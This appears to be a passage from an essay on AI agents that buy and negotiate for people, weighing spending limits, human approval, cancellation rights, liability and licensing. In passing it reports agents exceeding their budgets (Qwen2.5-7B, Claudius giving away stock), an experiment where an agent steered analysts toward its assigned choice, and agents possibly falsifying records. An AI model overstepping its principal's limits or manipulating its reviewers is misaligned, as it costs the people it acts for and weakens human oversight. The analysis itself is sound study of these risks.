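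Errors that many agents share are worse than independent ones. Suppose 10,000 buyers' agents each misjudge the value of a product by about $100, independently, and too high as often as too low. Their average error will typically be about $1, so the market price will hardly change. If all the agents are copies of one model that overestimates the value by $100, the average error is $100 and the price may rise for everyone.

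Hadfield and Koh point out that prices would then stop reflecting what people want. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse.

### Spending limits and human approval

A spending limit reduces the damage from a bad purchase, but it also blocks good purchases above the limit. An agent limited to $80 per purchase could still make a hundred bad purchases, so the principal would need a total limit as well. Claudius had an $80 limit on single purchases, which didn't stop it from giving away its stock.

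It also matters who enforces the limit. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded many of the budgets in its instructions. A bank can refuse a payment even if the agent has agreed to it, but by then the agent may have signed a contract that its principal can't pay for, so the other side would need to check the limit before signing.

Another option is to require a person's approval for deals above a certain price. Suppose reviewing a deal takes five minutes of the person's time, worth $3. If 2% of an agent's deals are bad and each bad deal wastes half its price, a perfect review saves an average of 1% of the price, so reviewing is worthwhile only for deals above $300. If the reviewer catches half of the bad deals, the threshold rises to $600. Requiring approval for deals that gain someone $2 would remove most of the reason to use an agent.

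Attention is already scarce where people use many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in the company's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic sells agents and uses them unusually heavily, but a firm whose agents negotiated around the clock could face similar delays.

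A reviewer may also rely too much on the agent's own account of a deal. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 data analysts made four choices with an agent's help. Each choice was between two reasonable options, and a secret coin toss determined which one the agent argued for. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without the agent's influence. Analysts who had already expressed a different opinion changed their minds in 60% of cases.

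Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. Analysts who worked with AI were faster and made fewer serious errors, but reviewers' approval will be a weak check on an agent that has been favouring its developer and can give plausible reasons for its choice. Reviewers should find it easier to catch an obvious mistake, such as buying a second identical snowboard.

Whether a deal needs a person's approval could depend on the agent's confidence instead of the price. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting AI decide when it was confident enough, and leaving other cases to people, was close to the best possible arrangement. People would have less to review, but they wouldn't catch an agent that was confident because a manipulator had convinced it.

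### Cancellation periods

A right to cancel lets deals go ahead immediately and gives people time to correct mistakes. But the other side can't rely on the agreement until the cancellation period ends. If the neighbour has two weeks to withdraw, the factory owner will wait two weeks before ordering a custom-made silencer. Cancellation also works badly for sales of information, since a buyer who has read a confidential report can't give back what they learned.

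Fast agents could abuse this right. An agent might book ten holiday flats, keep searching, and cancel nine of the bookings on the last day. If each cancellation costs an owner $20 because other guests have booked elsewhere, the owners lose $180, even if the extra choice was worth only a few dollars to the guest. A $20 cancellation fee would stop this, but someone whose agent had made an honest mistake would have to pay it too.

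The right to cancel also doesn't help people who don't know they have a bad deal. In Project Deal, participants with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

### Liability and institutions for agents

In its account of Project Deal, quoted by Futurism, Anthropic claims that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Hadfield and Koh go into more detail, and consider registering every agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything the agent does. The other side would then know whom to sue, but few existing legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. The usual rules for human agents also make a principal responsible only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority.

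Those rules are hard to apply to software with broad instructions. Suppose the neighbour tells an agent to "sort out the noise" and the agent agrees to pay 110. If the law holds the neighbour to the agreement, the owner can safely order the silencer, and the neighbour has a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully. If the law releases the neighbour whenever an agent exceeds its authority, the owner has to check that authority before spending 65, and if a cheaper silencer turned up, the neighbour could claim that the agent had overstepped.

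Making the developer pay would encourage it to build more careful agents. It would also give the neighbour less reason to write clear instructions, and the developer might charge more or refuse to let its agents make unusual deals. When the loss is only 10, a lawsuit isn't worthwhile under any of these rules.

Hadfield and Koh's other route is to give agents legal personhood, as the law does for corporations. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, but it would need assets that a court could seize. This would answer the objection that a court gains nothing by punishing software that its owner can delete. But an agent with assets of 50 could guarantee only 50 of an 82.50 payment, and money that backs its promises can't be spent on anything else.

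Records of past conduct would help people avoid unreliable agents, but Hadfield and Koh question whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent permanently. Relying on long records could also lead everyone to use a few established agents, and agents might falsify or trade their records. Someone would have to verify the records and decide when to erase them.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. If the neighbour's and the owner's agents run on different platforms, each platform could enforce its own rules and still leave the disagreement over the silencer unresolved. Baronchelli argues that people need to be able to reach someone with the authority to correct a harmful outcome, even if many agents caused it.

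Governments could also license agents for fields such as law or finance, as they license professionals. Hadfield and Koh suggest that licences might require particular training, or restrict agents to approved platforms where others can monitor them. Licensing could keep out easily manipulated agents before they do harm, but testing takes time and money, which favours large developers. Regulators would also have to decide how much a developer could change a model before it needed a new test.
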